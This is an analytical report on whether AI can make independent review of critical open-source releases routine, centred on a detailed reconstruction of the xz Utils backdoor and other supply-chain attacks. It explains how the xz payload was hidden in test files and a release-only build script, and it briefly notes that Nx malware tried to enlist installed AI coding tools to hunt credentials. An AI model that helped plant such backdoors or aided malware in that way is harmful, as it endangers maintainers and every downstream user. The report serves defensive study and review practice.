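# Can AI assistance make independent review of critical open-source software routine?

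## What independent review of a release has to establish

Anyone may read, change and share the source code, the text that programmers write, of open-source software. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source software. Small teams, and sometimes one unpaid person, maintain components that thousands of other programs depend on. Projects publish their work as releases, which are numbered versions for others to install. Few releases get an independent review, meaning one by someone who neither wrote the release nor answers to those who did.

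Attackers have exploited that gap, most famously in the compression software xz Utils in 2024. Large language models have since become good at finding faults in code. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, dates the change to spring 2026 in an interview with Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Until then, maintainers complained mainly about worthless AI-written reports. Now they get more genuine findings than they can handle. Whether AI could make review a routine check depends on what the check has to show, and many people handle a release before anyone runs it.

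### From the author's change to the user's machine

Suppose a contributor proposes a change to a small library written in C. A maintainer, who has the right to accept changes and publish releases, reads it and adds it to the public repository, which holds the project's shared files and the full history of changes to them. Each recorded change is called a commit. Most projects keep this history with a program named Git, on a host such as GitHub. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) explains that projects often add continuous integration, a set of automatic jobs that compile the program and run its tests after each change, and typically block a change that fails.

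When enough has changed, a maintainer makes a release. For a C library, this usually means packing the source files into an archive, or tarball, and uploading it. The tarball rarely matches the repository exactly because release tools add generated files, such as scripts that determine how to compile the program on a given machine. Przymus and Durieux regard differences between the two as normal.

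The route then depends on the kind of software. In a Linux distribution such as Debian, a package maintainer, who usually has no part in the original project, takes the archive, adjusts it, and submits it for the distribution's own machines to compile. The maintainer sees the whole release at once, and it can differ from the previous version by thousands or even millions of lines. A language registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, has no such maintainer. The project uploads a finished package and the registry passes it on. In both cases, a package manager on the user's machine then downloads and installs the program and everything it depends on.

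Incidents have occurred all along this path. The table draws on a catalogue of threats, each with a known incident, from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting the path.

| Step | Who handles it | Known incident |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and accepting a change | Contributors, maintainers | SushiSwap: a contractor with repository access added a malicious change |
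| Storing the source | Repository host or the project's own server | PHP: an intruder on the Git server added two malicious changes |
| Choosing what to build | Whoever makes the release | The Great Suspender: the published program did not come from its stated source |
| Compiling | Release maker, build service or distribution | SolarWinds: an implant altered the program during each build |
| Publishing | Anyone with upload credentials | Codecov: an attacker uploaded a malicious file with leaked credentials |
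| Distributing | Registries, distributions, mirrors | A researcher ran package mirrors that could have served malicious files |
| Choosing a package | The user | Browserify: an attacker published a malicious package under a similar name |

Someone who reads the repository, however carefully, covers the first two rows. The rest happens afterwards.

### Three questions about one file

An artifact is any file that somebody ships, such as a release archive or a compiled program. Its hash identifies it: a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file changes. A careful user would want to know whether the compiled program comes from the published source, who built it and where, and whether the source is free of serious flaws and sabotage. Each question needs its own evidence, and an artifact may have good evidence on one and none on another.

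A second builder can test whether a program matches its source if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source in the same specified environment gets a bit-for-bit identical program. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* reserves the word "verified" for builds that independent parties have repeated. The distinction matters because a reproducible build protects no one until someone repeats it.

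The Reproducible Builds project, which promotes the practice, says in its *Definitions* that the source for a build can be either a copy of the repository at a given revision or a source archive. A program can therefore be reproducible from an archive containing files that reviewers of the repository never saw. Such files are common. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) examined 28 Java packages and found that 23 shipped at least one source file missing from the matching commit. *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (2026) reports that the npm package for Vite, a web-development tool, also contains ready-to-run files that are not in its Git repository. Release tools presumably add most of these files, which is also why an extra file attracts little attention.

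When a package does not state which commit it was built from, a tool has to infer the commit before the package can be compared with its source. *No Snake Oil* (2026) compared two such tools on 5,066 Python releases that both could rebuild. The tools chose the same repository and commit for 96.3% of the releases, and some of the mismatches arose only because a project had moved. *SoK* (2025), a survey of reproducibility in scripting languages, describes a method that counts "phantom files", which are files in the package that are not in the repository. On about 14,000 Python packages, the count differed significantly between the right repository and a wrong one.

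An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact that records who built it and where. According to *SoK*, an attestation from a trusted signer such as GitHub ties a release to its exact source revision, build scripts and build environment. Verifying that statement does not test whether the source produces the released artifact. For Vite 7.3.7, *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* verified the signed link to the expected commit but did not reproduce the build, so it has evidence of the release's origin but not of that match. The attestation for a companion plugin was also valid but pointed to a different commit from the one under study, so a reviewer who had read only the expected commit would have read the wrong code for the plugin.

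Reproducible builds and attestations can show that an artifact comes from a particular commit, so that a review of the commit also applies to what people install. They don't show whether the code is any good. SLSA's own list of exclusions includes code quality and producers who intend to ship malicious software.

### Accidents and sabotage

A vulnerability is a flaw, usually accidental, that an attacker could use. A backdoor is hidden functionality that someone added on purpose to gain access. In code, it is typically activated by a secret trigger. Kokkonis and colleagues give the example of a tampered release of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, in which entering a particular string as the user name gave full remote control of the machine.

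Accidental flaws, unlike planted ones, haven't been deliberately hidden, and they fall into familiar types, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. A test can often reveal one because the program crashes. They are therefore suited to fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of automatically generated inputs. By August 2023, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects had helped to fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects.

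A program with a backdoor can run without crashing and pass its ordinary tests, and the saboteur will have tried to hide the backdoor from reviewers. Binary files, which hold data rather than readable text, are an obvious hiding place. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* that when such a file changes, reviewers have no readable comparison of the old and new versions. About a third of the 66 projects they scored kept binary files among their tests. A contributor's record may not reveal the sabotage either. The xz Utils attacker made only eight malicious commits in 2.6 years of work on the project.

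Accidental flaws and sabotage are harder to tell apart in practice than in the definitions, because code does not show its author's intent and a planted weakness may look like an ordinary mistake. A reviewer who reports such a weakness as a mistake has still done the useful part of the job. Sabotage that resembles no known kind of mistake is a bigger problem, since a reviewer with an excellent record of finding accidental flaws may have no record of finding that kind of sabotage.

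A few measures summarize a reviewer's record. Precision is the share of a reviewer's alarms that are right. Recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer finds. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags. Lily, a tool that uses no language model, fuzzes a new version for ten minutes and looks for behaviour that is both new and unusual for that software. Kokkonis and colleagues tested it on 50 backdoored and 50 safe releases. It caught 83% of the backdoors on average and flagged 4.3% of the safe releases.

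In a test set where half the releases have backdoors, those figures imply a precision of about 95%. Backdoors are far rarer in real releases. If, for illustration, one release in a thousand had a backdoor, Lily would catch 83 of the 100 backdoors in 100,000 releases and raise about 4,300 false alarms, for a precision under 2%. A precision figure for backdoor detection therefore means little without the proportion of releases that have backdoors.

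### What a language model does with code

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text, including code, to predict what text comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. Given a file, or the difference between two versions, and a request to look for security problems, it produces a list of suspected faults with reasons. Used this way, it runs no code and has only the material it was given. An agent runs the same model in a loop with tools. The model outputs a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the model, until the model produces a report. An agent can therefore search a whole repository, compile the program, compare a release archive with the repository, or try an input to see whether a suspected flaw causes a crash. AI review can use a model alone or an agent. Developers also combine models with fixed rules. In the framework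 of Yan and colleagues, for example, scripts count binary files, and a model checks whether the description of a proposed change fits what the change does.

A problem reported by an AI model is a hypothesis until someone confirms it. Anthropic (2026) runs its Claude models over open-source projects and sends the findings to outside security firms for triage. The firms decide whether each reported problem is real and how serious it is before the project's maintainers hear of it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses the word "candidates" for the models' findings before triage. Its "true positive rate" is the share of reviewed findings that turned out to be real, a kind of precision. The figure is easy to misread because in statistics the same phrase normally means recall.

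### Which software counts as critical

Nobody could review every release of every package, so someone has to decide which ones to review. Distributions already have rough priority labels. Debian, with well over 15,000 packages, marks a package "required" if the system may break without it, "important" if an experienced Unix user would be very surprised to find it missing, and "standard" if it belongs in a modest text-only installation. Nearly everything else is "optional". The label depends only on what a package does directly for the user, not on how many other packages need it, so libraries almost never rank above "optional". For security this is close to backwards, because a backdoor in a library reaches every program that loads it.

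Yan and colleagues started from the 319 Debian packages with the three higher labels, but could use only the 66 that had valid public GitHub repositories. They offset the bias against libraries by also counting how many high-priority packages depend on each project, and xz Utils got the maximum score on this measure. For registries such as npm, they suggest counting dependent packages and downloads.

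OpenSSF's Criticality Score tries to put the matter in one number between 0 and 1. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index*, which uses the score to choose projects and aims eventually to cover the top 10,000, gives the formula:

score = (1 / Σα) × Σ [ α × log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T)) ]

S is a project's value on a given measure, T is a ceiling that limits how much that measure can contribute, and α is its weight. The logarithms keep very large values from dominating the score. The weights sum to 8.5. The number of dependents, estimated from mentions in other projects' commit messages, has a weight of 2. Most of the remaining weight goes to measures of activity, such as contributors, commits, recent releases and comments on issues.

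The Linux Foundation's sample project, with 4,000 contributors and 39,830 dependents, scores 0.94 by this formula. (The index prints 0.84 because it wrongly adds the weights up to 9.5.) A hypothetical library with the same number of dependents and a 15-year history, but ten contributors from two organisations, one commit a week and a handful of issues, would score roughly 0.5. The formula therefore ranks widely used components lower when they have little activity, although these are the components that most need outside review.

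OpenSSF knows about this weakness. Its *Set of Critical Open Source Projects* (2023) combined the score with usage surveys, audit programmes and discussion, and its working group did not count a low score against a project. The set has about 150 entries, including OpenSSH and systemd, the two programs through which the xz backdoor worked, but not xz Utils. The working group warns that an omission may only mean that nobody considered the project. Usage surveys have gaps too. Wheeler co-wrote a count of the most popular libraries inside applications, and notes in its announcement, *Now available* (2024), that the method necessarily undercounts system packages.

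None of these lists is adequate as it stands. A better one would probably choose packages by their dependents, then add everything those packages load or need for their builds. It would also need upkeep. In *OpenSSF Securing Critical Projects Working Group*, Montazery, Mendoza and Edelsohn (2023) hoped to automate more of that work.

### When review counts as routine

"Routine" needs a fixed meaning, or any large batch of audits will seem to qualify. Review of critical open-source software is routine when all of these hold:

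1. Reviewers examine every release of a critical set that someone has defined in advance.
2. They finish before wide installation.
3. At least one of them comes from outside the project.
4. They publish the result, tied to the exact hash of what they examined.
5. Somebody can keep up the cost.

Every release needs review, so the most common kind of audit, a thorough look at one version followed by years of unexamined updates, is not enough. The timing matters because damage comes quickly. The tampered vsFTPd release and a similar one of ProFTPD, another file server, could be downloaded for several days before anyone noticed. The reviewer must be an outsider because the saboteur may be an insider, as in the xz case, where the attacker had maintainer rights.

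Reviewers have to publish their results even when they find nothing, and give their names, the tools they used and the hash of what they reviewed. Otherwise users cannot tell a release in which a reviewer found nothing from one that nobody reviewed. A version number cannot replace the hash, because the repository, the archive and the registry package can all have the same version number but contain different files.

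The fifth condition, cost, is the one people most easily assume is met now that machine time is getting cheaper, but it includes the hours of those who receive the findings. The OpenSSL team, which maintains the encryption library used by much of the web, told Poireault in August 2026 that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, described the kernel's private security list as "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. A scheme that examined every release and left the maintainers to sort through the output would fail this condition even if the models cost nothing to run.

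## The xz backdoor and other attacks on open-source releases

xz Utils is a set of compression programs built around a library called liblzma. Lasse Collin and a few others designed its file format between 2005 and 2008, and Linux distributions came to rely on it for their packages and even for the kernel. Collin looked after it for years, unpaid and mostly alone. On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL database developer at Microsoft, announced that the two latest releases contained a backdoor. It let whoever held one particular secret key run commands on a server through OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to machines remotely, without ever logging in.

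Few attacks have left such a full record, because the mailing list, bug reports and repository were all public. Collin also published a statement of the facts, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, on the project's website, and a review of each of the attacker's commits.

### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

An account under the name Jia Tan sent its first patch, which added a settings file for text editors, to the xz mailing list on 29 October 2021. More small, harmless patches followed, and Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, dates the first one that Collin merged to February 2022. In November 2021, the same account also submitted a change to another project, libarchive, that replaced a function for printing messages with a less safe one, and the developers accepted it. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, call this the account's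 first suspicious commit but could not tell whether it was related to xz.

In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the xz mailing list that patches sat for years. By then Collin had merged four of Tan's patches. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Tan might have a bigger role in future. Kumar answered in June that nothing would move until there was a new maintainer. "I haven't lost interest but my ability to care has been fairly limited," Collin replied, citing long-term mental health problems and noting that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June Collin described Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

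Cox thinks that whoever ran the Tan account probably invented the complainers to gain more control for Tan, and that this worked. The main evidence comes from the journalist Brian Krebs, who noted that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new people on the mailing list in that period, six of whom were active only then, but found no direct link between the accounts. The effect of the pressure is also hard to judge. Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Tan before the harshest messages arrived, so the pressure may only have hurried a decision that Collin, who was overworked, was already close to making.

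By the end of December 2022 Tan could merge changes directly. Przymus and Durieux sorted every line the account changed and found more documentation and translations than program code. During 2023 Tan did most of the routine work, answering users, announcing releases and maintaining the automated tests. Some of this work gave Tan control of the project's channels. For example, Tan became the contact for Google's fuzzing service in March 2023 and took over the website in January 2024.

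Tan also began to make the release archives. The first were versions 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and Collin has since checked all five and found them clean. Cox also credits Tan with building version 5.4.2 in March 2023, but Collin made that archive and Tan signed the tag that marks the version in the repository, according to Collin's commit review for Tukaani.

### What the repository contained and what it lacked

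On 23 February 2024 Tan added binary test files to the repository, two of which held the backdoor in disguised form. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files to test against, and the xz documentation had long explained that many of them were made by hand and had no more readable source. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0, with an altered build script in the release archive. When a distribution compiled its package from that archive, the script extracted the hidden code and built it into liblzma. Version 5.6.1, with an updated backdoor, followed on 9 March.

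Accounts of the case are often imprecise about where the backdoor was. Kokkonis and colleagues, for example, write that the attackers embedded it in the Git repository. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, had reported more exactly on the first day that most of the code was in the committed test files and one part was only in the release archives. Collin's statement confirms that the repository never included the trigger code and that the test files are harmless without it. Compiling xz from the repository therefore produced a clean program, and someone reading the repository could see the test files but no code that used them in an attack.

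Tan also added the build script's name to the list of files that Git should leave out of the repository. Lins and colleagues describe this as concealment, but Collin marks the entry as correct in his review, because release tools generate the genuine script. Collin's reading is more convincing. It is also more worrying, since it means the attacker needed no unusual step to keep the script out of reviewers' sight.

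Distributions were accustomed to such archives. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that a hosting site generates straight from the repository. They could not work out where the code came from for 9, and the rest used archives that the projects had prepared separately.

OpenSSH itself does not use xz. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. Distributions without that modification, such as Arch Linux and Gentoo, were not exposed in this way. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd stop loading liblzma by default, which would close this route, and the project merged the change on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated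 that this change made the attacker hurry.

Meanwhile the attacker was pressing distributions to adopt the new version. Tan began emailing a Fedora packager on 27 February. An account called Hans Jansen had contributed a speed feature in 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, and on 25 March it asked Debian to take 5.6.1. Accounts with no history supported the request, and Debian updated two days later. Tan asked Ubuntu to follow on 28 March. By then the backdoor had reached the development versions of Debian and Fedora and the Fedora 40 beta, but no stable release of either. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

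### How Freund found it

In a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Freund described needing a quiet machine for small benchmarks and noticing that OpenSSH processes were using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts they were handling failed at once because of wrong user names. This differs a little from the usual story, in which Freund was investigating slow logins. A profiling tool traced the time to liblzma but could not identify the function responsible. Freund then remembered an odd error that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory faults, had reported during automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier. "Really required a lot of coincidences," Freund wrote.

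Only afterwards did Freund measure the logins. A failed one took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 with the old. Freund first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, then found the same code in the project's own archives. Freund told Debian and a private list of distribution security teams on 28 March, 33 days after the release of 5.6.0, and the public a day later. Tan's first patch was then two years and five months old. (Przymus and Durieux give 2.6 years, but their own dates make it 2.4.)

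Users of Red Hat's distributions also saw symptoms before Freund's report, running into Valgrind errors in liblzma on 4 March. Tan committed a supposed fix on 8 March as a diversion and replaced the two test files the next day, saying that the originals had contained random data that nobody could reproduce. The new files removed the errors, and nobody publicly questioned the explanation.

### What an outside reviewer could have noticed

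An outsider had several chances to notice something before Freund did, and each would have taken a different kind of work:

- **2022, the complaints.** The accounts demanding a new maintainer had no history elsewhere. A reviewer would have had to investigate people instead of code, and to distrust complaints of a sort that unpaid maintainers receive all the time.
- **July 2023, the fuzzing settings.** Tan had Google's fuzzing service switch off the speed feature that Jansen had contributed, citing a compatibility problem. An automatic check labelled the request ready to merge because Tan was a listed contact for xz. A reviewer would have had to ask which code would now go untested.
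- **23 February 2024, the test files.** Freund pointed out that no test in 5.6.0 used them. Collin's review weakens that clue, because the project's test script picks up every file in the folder, so adding a file also adds a test. A reviewer would have had to insist on a program that could regenerate the files, against the project's long-standing custom.
- **Late February 2024, the sandbox.** One commit contained a stray full stop in a build file, and the effect was to switch off a sandbox, a feature that limits what a program can do if someone takes it over. This was in plain text in the repository. Close reading could have caught it, or a test that the compiled program still had its sandbox.
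- **24 February 2024, the archive.** A reviewer would have had to compare the archive with the repository, set aside the generated files that belonged there, and compare the remaining ones with their originals.
- **March 2024, the Valgrind errors.** Somebody would have had to trace them to their cause instead of accepting the maintainer's fix.
- **March 2024, the delay.** A reviewer of a compression library would have had to time logins in another project's program. Even Freund saw no slowdown at first when starting the server by hand.

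The archive was the best of these chances, since it contained the one part of the attack that the repository lacked. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?* (2025), by the Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen, concludes that a diligent packager could not reasonably have caught it there. Even in the clean release 5.8.1, the archive adds a configuration script of 26,434 lines, a build helper of 11,524 lines and dozens of other files that the repository lacks. One of them is a genuine 274-line copy of the script that the attacker altered. Such files are hard to read even when they are harmless, because they mix two languages and routinely run text as commands.

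Kekäläinen found one visible clue. The header of the altered script gave its version as 30, while copies in other Debian packages had numbers such as 3 or 5. Checking every such file in every package by hand would be far too much work, but a program can collect all the copies of a build script in a distribution and list the ones that match no known original. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, a blog post that blames poor auditing of archives for part of the attack's success, calls such auditing "hard and boring work for humans", which is a fair reason to automate it. Kekäläinen also suggests giving long comparisons to a language model, and experiments can test whether a model would flag such a script.

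Before the release of 5.4.5, Collin noticed that Tan's archive had the wrong file ownership and permissions. The simplest explanation was that Tan had run the wrong command, but Tan would not admit it. Collin independently built an archive, compared the two, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have revealed the altered script, but it might not have proved tampering, because different versions of the release tools also produce different files.

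Some Debian developers doubted that closing the gap between archive and repository would have helped. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a discussion on Debian's mailing list, Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the script there too. One reply was that more developers now build and test from the repository than from archives. The attacker could have adapted as Bernat described, but at greater risk of being caught. The script would have been in a public commit under Tan's name, where people expect changes to be small and explained, and it would have run for everyone who compiled the development version. Malka (2025) argues for build checks in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, although Lins and colleagues warn that a reproducible build from a tampered archive does not help.

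### Where the bad code entered in other attacks

Other attackers have put their code in at different points, and the point of entry had a lot to do with who noticed.

| Attack | Where the bad code entered | Who noticed | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD, 2010 | Release archive, replaced by an intruder on the project's server | An outsider who saw that the source had changed | Several days |
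| vsFTPd, 2011 | Release archive, replaced in the same way | A user who reported the download | Several days |
| PHP, 2021 | Repository, through the project's Git server | Developers reading new commits | Hours |
| xz Utils, 2024 | Release archive made by a maintainer, with hidden data in the repository | A developer of another program, while benchmarking | 33 days |
| Nx, 2025 | npm package, published with a stolen token | Users | Hours |
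| chalk and debug, 2025 | npm packages, published from a maintainer's hijacked account | Security companies that scan new packages, and users | About two hours or less |

The PHP attack was the least successful. The attackers disguised their two commits as typo fixes by well-known PHP developers, but other developers routinely read incoming changes, and the code never reached a release. The attacks on two file servers, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, bypassed this kind of review by replacing the finished archive. The vsFTPd intruder did not have the author's signing key, so anyone who checked the signature on the tampered archive would have seen it fail, but presumably few people checked.

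Checking signatures would not have caught the xz backdoor, because Tan was authorized to sign releases and the signatures on 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 were valid. Any other check that verifies only that an authorized person published a file would have missed it too.

In the two registry attacks of 2025, attackers published malicious versions of packages without putting the added code in the projects' repositories. In August, attackers used a flaw in the automated jobs of Nx, a JavaScript build tool, to steal the token the project used to publish to npm. Their versions searched developers' machines for passwords and keys, and tried to use AI coding tools already installed there to help. In September, a fake support email tricked the maintainer of chalk and debug, two small packages that a huge number of JavaScript programs load, into giving away login details. The attacker's versions tried to divert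 cryptocurrency payments made in web browsers.

Both registry attacks lasted only hours, partly because the code acted on everyone who installed it and so was noticed quickly. The xz backdoor did nothing visible unless the holder of the key connected. Waiting a day before installing new versions would have protected users from both registry attacks, but not from xz. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily, their fuzzing tool, would probably have stopped the PHP, vsFTPd and ProFTPD backdoors, but they do not include xz.

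Routine review would have to do different things to catch each kind of attack. For the registry attacks, it means quickly checking every new package, which machines already do in part. For the archive attacks, it means comparing the archive with its source, which is mechanical once someone has decided which differences are normal. To catch the xz backdoor, a reviewer would also have had to be willing to doubt a maintainer in good standing.

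### Does AI make such campaigns cheaper?

Language models are now good at much of the work Tan did to earn trust. Przymus and Durieux suspect that the account already used automatic translation, because it covered so many languages, and they found signs of grammar checkers and tools that list compiler warnings to fix. They argue that language models could generate believable contributions and so build false credibility more easily. This is a reasonable inference from one case, but they offer no data on it. The xz campaign itself isn't evidence for it either, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, when the pressure emails were already months old and Tan was weeks away from merging changes directly.

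The effect may be small. The complaints that pushed Collin were a handful of short messages that anybody could have written in an afternoon. The hard parts were the years of waiting and the backdoor itself, which Kekäläinen thinks took unusual expertise and creativity. A model that writes patches and emails helps little with either. Easy contributions may also become less useful to an attacker, because maintainers have less reason to treat tidy documentation fixes as a sign of commitment if anyone can produce a hundred in a day.

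Those arguments apply to a single campaign, though, and the saving is probably larger for someone who runs many. Waiting takes almost no effort if software keeps each account active, so one operator could cultivate dozens of projects and build a backdoor only for the one whose maintainers give in. Attackers were already trying more than one project. In April 2024 OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned that people had made similar approaches to JavaScript maintainers, which they described as friendly but aggressive and persistent. The warning contains no evidence that AI was involved.

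Przymus and Durieux propose crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person who submits them, so that easy fixes no longer build anyone's reputation. This would work for contributors who disclose their tools, but an attacker would not disclose them. Lins and colleagues focus on identity. Before Debian admits a new maintainer's signing key, existing maintainers must meet the person and check an identity document. A language model cannot attend that meeting, so the check stays as hard to pass even as text becomes easier to produce. However, attackers can steal identities or bribe their owners, and some developers of privacy software would be in danger if their names became public. Checking identities would also add work for projects like xz, where the problem began with a maintainer who had too little help.

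### What the known cases leave out

The attacks described here are only the ones that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how common such attacks are or what share of them review catches. Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), does not believe that xz was the only attempt and thinks that similar operations have succeeded before. Kekäläinen fears that Debian may contain similar backdoors. Both are informed guesses. Neither man can point to an example, but that is not reassuring, because a successful attack would have gone unnoticed.

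The known attacks are probably the clumsier or unluckier ones. The xz backdoor caused errors and used enough processor time for an outsider to notice. Kekäläinen estimates that without the half-second delay it caused, the backdoor would most likely have stayed hidden for months or years. The discovery times in the table are therefore probably shorter than those for attacks in general. An attacker who studied the xz reports would also know which mistakes to avoid.

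The clues also look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. After the announcement, people went through everything Tan had touched. Przymus and Durieux count 322 users who interacted with the project afterwards, only five of whom had been active in the months before. Collin published a first draft of the commit review in mid-April 2024 and version 1.0 at the end of May, with most entries marked "OK". So even the person who knew the code best, and who knew whom to suspect, needed about two months.

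The reports also contain very little about false alarms. Poorly explained commits, opaque test files, impatient users and archives that differ from the repository all turned up in the xz case, but they are also common in honest projects. Only a check of ordinary releases, including those nobody has reason to suspect, can establish how common they are.

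## How much review volunteers and funders provide now

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, and meant that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will soon notice any problem and somebody will see how to fix it. The xz case only partly fits, because a stranger to the project did find the backdoor, but only through its symptoms and after it had shipped. The law also depends on a project having enough reviewers, and researchers can count them.

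### How many people look after a project

*A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) gives the bus factor, the smallest number of developers who together made half the commits, for 189.9 million public projects. It is one in 96.5% of them. Many people commit under several names or addresses, and the figure was 90.2% before the researchers merged these duplicates. Merging them lowered the bus factor to one in nearly two-thirds of the projects where it had seemed higher.

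Most of these must be hobby projects that nobody else uses, so the figure is weak evidence about critical software. A study of PyPI packages is slightly more relevant. It used OpenSSF's Scorecard, which rates repositories on 18 security measures and is separate from the Criticality Score. One measure, "Maintained", gives full marks for about a commit a week over the past 90 days. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites the study's finding that 75.9% of packages scored 0 on this measure. A small, finished library can score 0 and still be sound, but its users may struggle to find anyone to read a report about it.

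The best recent figures on pay come from a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers. The news report *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* says that 60% were unpaid, and most of those would have liked to be paid. For 24%, maintenance was part of a salaried job. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow published security practices. An article about the survey on DEV Community, a site for programmers, adds that 61% of the unpaid maintainers worked alone, compared with 26% of the paid ones. Heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit* reports that 22% of all respondents had quit a project and another 38% had considered it.

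Tidelift was paying 19% of the people it surveyed. That share must be far lower among maintainers in general, so 60% is probably too low an estimate of how many are unpaid. OpenUK's *Open Source Skills Report 2026* (2026), from a British industry body, also gives "around 60%", but it may simply be repeating the older number. None of these figures covers the hours that maintainers spend on review. Those hours hardly matter for maintainers who work alone, because they can't independently review their own changes.

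### How often a second person reads a change

On GitHub, a contributor usually proposes a change as a pull request, which a maintainer merges or rejects. GitHub records who commented, so researchers can check whether anyone other than the author took part.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied code review in 2,860 public repositories from roughly May 2025 to February 2026. Each repository had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) and at least one change written by an AI agent. In the average project, 30.5% of the merged changes written by people had no human review, and in another 21.5% the author was the only person in the discussion. A second person had therefore looked at fewer than half of these changes.

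When all changes in the same data are pooled, so that busy projects count for more, only about 14% had no human review. In the median project the share is close to zero, so most projects rarely skip review, and a minority that often skip it raise the average across projects. That average is probably the better guide for critical software, because the worry is about quiet libraries with one or two maintainers, which barely affect the pooled figure.

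*On Autopilot?* (2026) counted differently and found that 19.8% of about 140,000 merged changes written by people had no comment or review from anyone except the author. Among changes people wrote with an AI tool, the share was 79%.

Both studies are about single changes, but users install releases. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) measured review at the release level, though its data are four years old. It covered the last ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four language registries. Its tool, Depdive, compares two published versions of a package, traces every changed line to the commit that introduced it, and looks for evidence on GitHub that somebody other than the commit's author reviewed it. Only 9% of the packages had full review for all their updates.

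| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged changes by people, average project | 52% had no second person |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged changes by AI agents, average project | 75% had no second person |
| *On Autopilot?* | Merged changes by people, pooled | 20% had no second person |
| *On Autopilot?* | Merged changes by people with an AI tool, pooled | 79% had no second person |
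| Imtiaz and Williams | Last ten updates of popular packages | 91% of packages had an update with unreviewed code |

The 75% figure for AI agents depends on who counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues count the person who started the agent. If the agent counts as the author instead, that person is a second reader and the result looks far better. Projects have also become more careful with agents' changes, and the share merged with no human review at all fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026.

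All these figures overstate how well code is reviewed, because a one-word approval counts as much as an afternoon's reading. The reviewer is usually a colleague on the same project, so even a perfect score would not amount to independent review. Depdive also has to leave out phantom files, which are files missing from the repository, and 20.1% of the updates contained at least one. The altered xz script was a phantom file.

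### Risk scores for 66 Debian packages

If reviewers are scarce, it would help to know which projects need them most. In November 2025, Yan and colleagues published scores for how easily someone could slip a backdoor into each of 66 high-priority Debian packages. Each score is a weighted sum of four parts.

| Dimension | Weight | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency impact | 0.3 | How important the package is, and how many important packages need it | Over 78% low risk |
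| Payload concealment | 0.2 | Binary files, by number and location | About 14% high risk |
| Community quality | 0.3 | Popularity, review habits, and how easily newcomers gain rights | Over 80% medium risk, 1.5% high |
| Continuous integration | 0.2 | Whether automated jobs rely on outside components that could change, and whether automatic dependency updates are on | 39.4% high risk |

Fixed rules determine most of the score by counting stars, direct commits, approvals, and the pull requests that people made before they gained rights. The language model, GPT-4o, only checks whether descriptions match their changes and sorts binary files into kinds such as test data or documentation, using only their paths and names. By the published weights, the model affects about a sixth of the total score. When Yan and colleagues swapped in newer models, the ranking of projects barely changed. They take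 this as a sign of robustness, but it may only reflect the model's small share of the score.

The paper's conclusion that weak community governance is the most widespread threat is true only in a limited sense, because the 80% are medium scores and an average of many measures tends to land in the middle. No package was high risk on the review measure, but 53% were high risk on the barrier to gaining rights. That measure combines the number of people who can merge or approve changes with the number of pull requests they made before gaining those rights. The finding is therefore less about careless reading than about how soon a project trusts a newcomer, which was also the weakness in xz.

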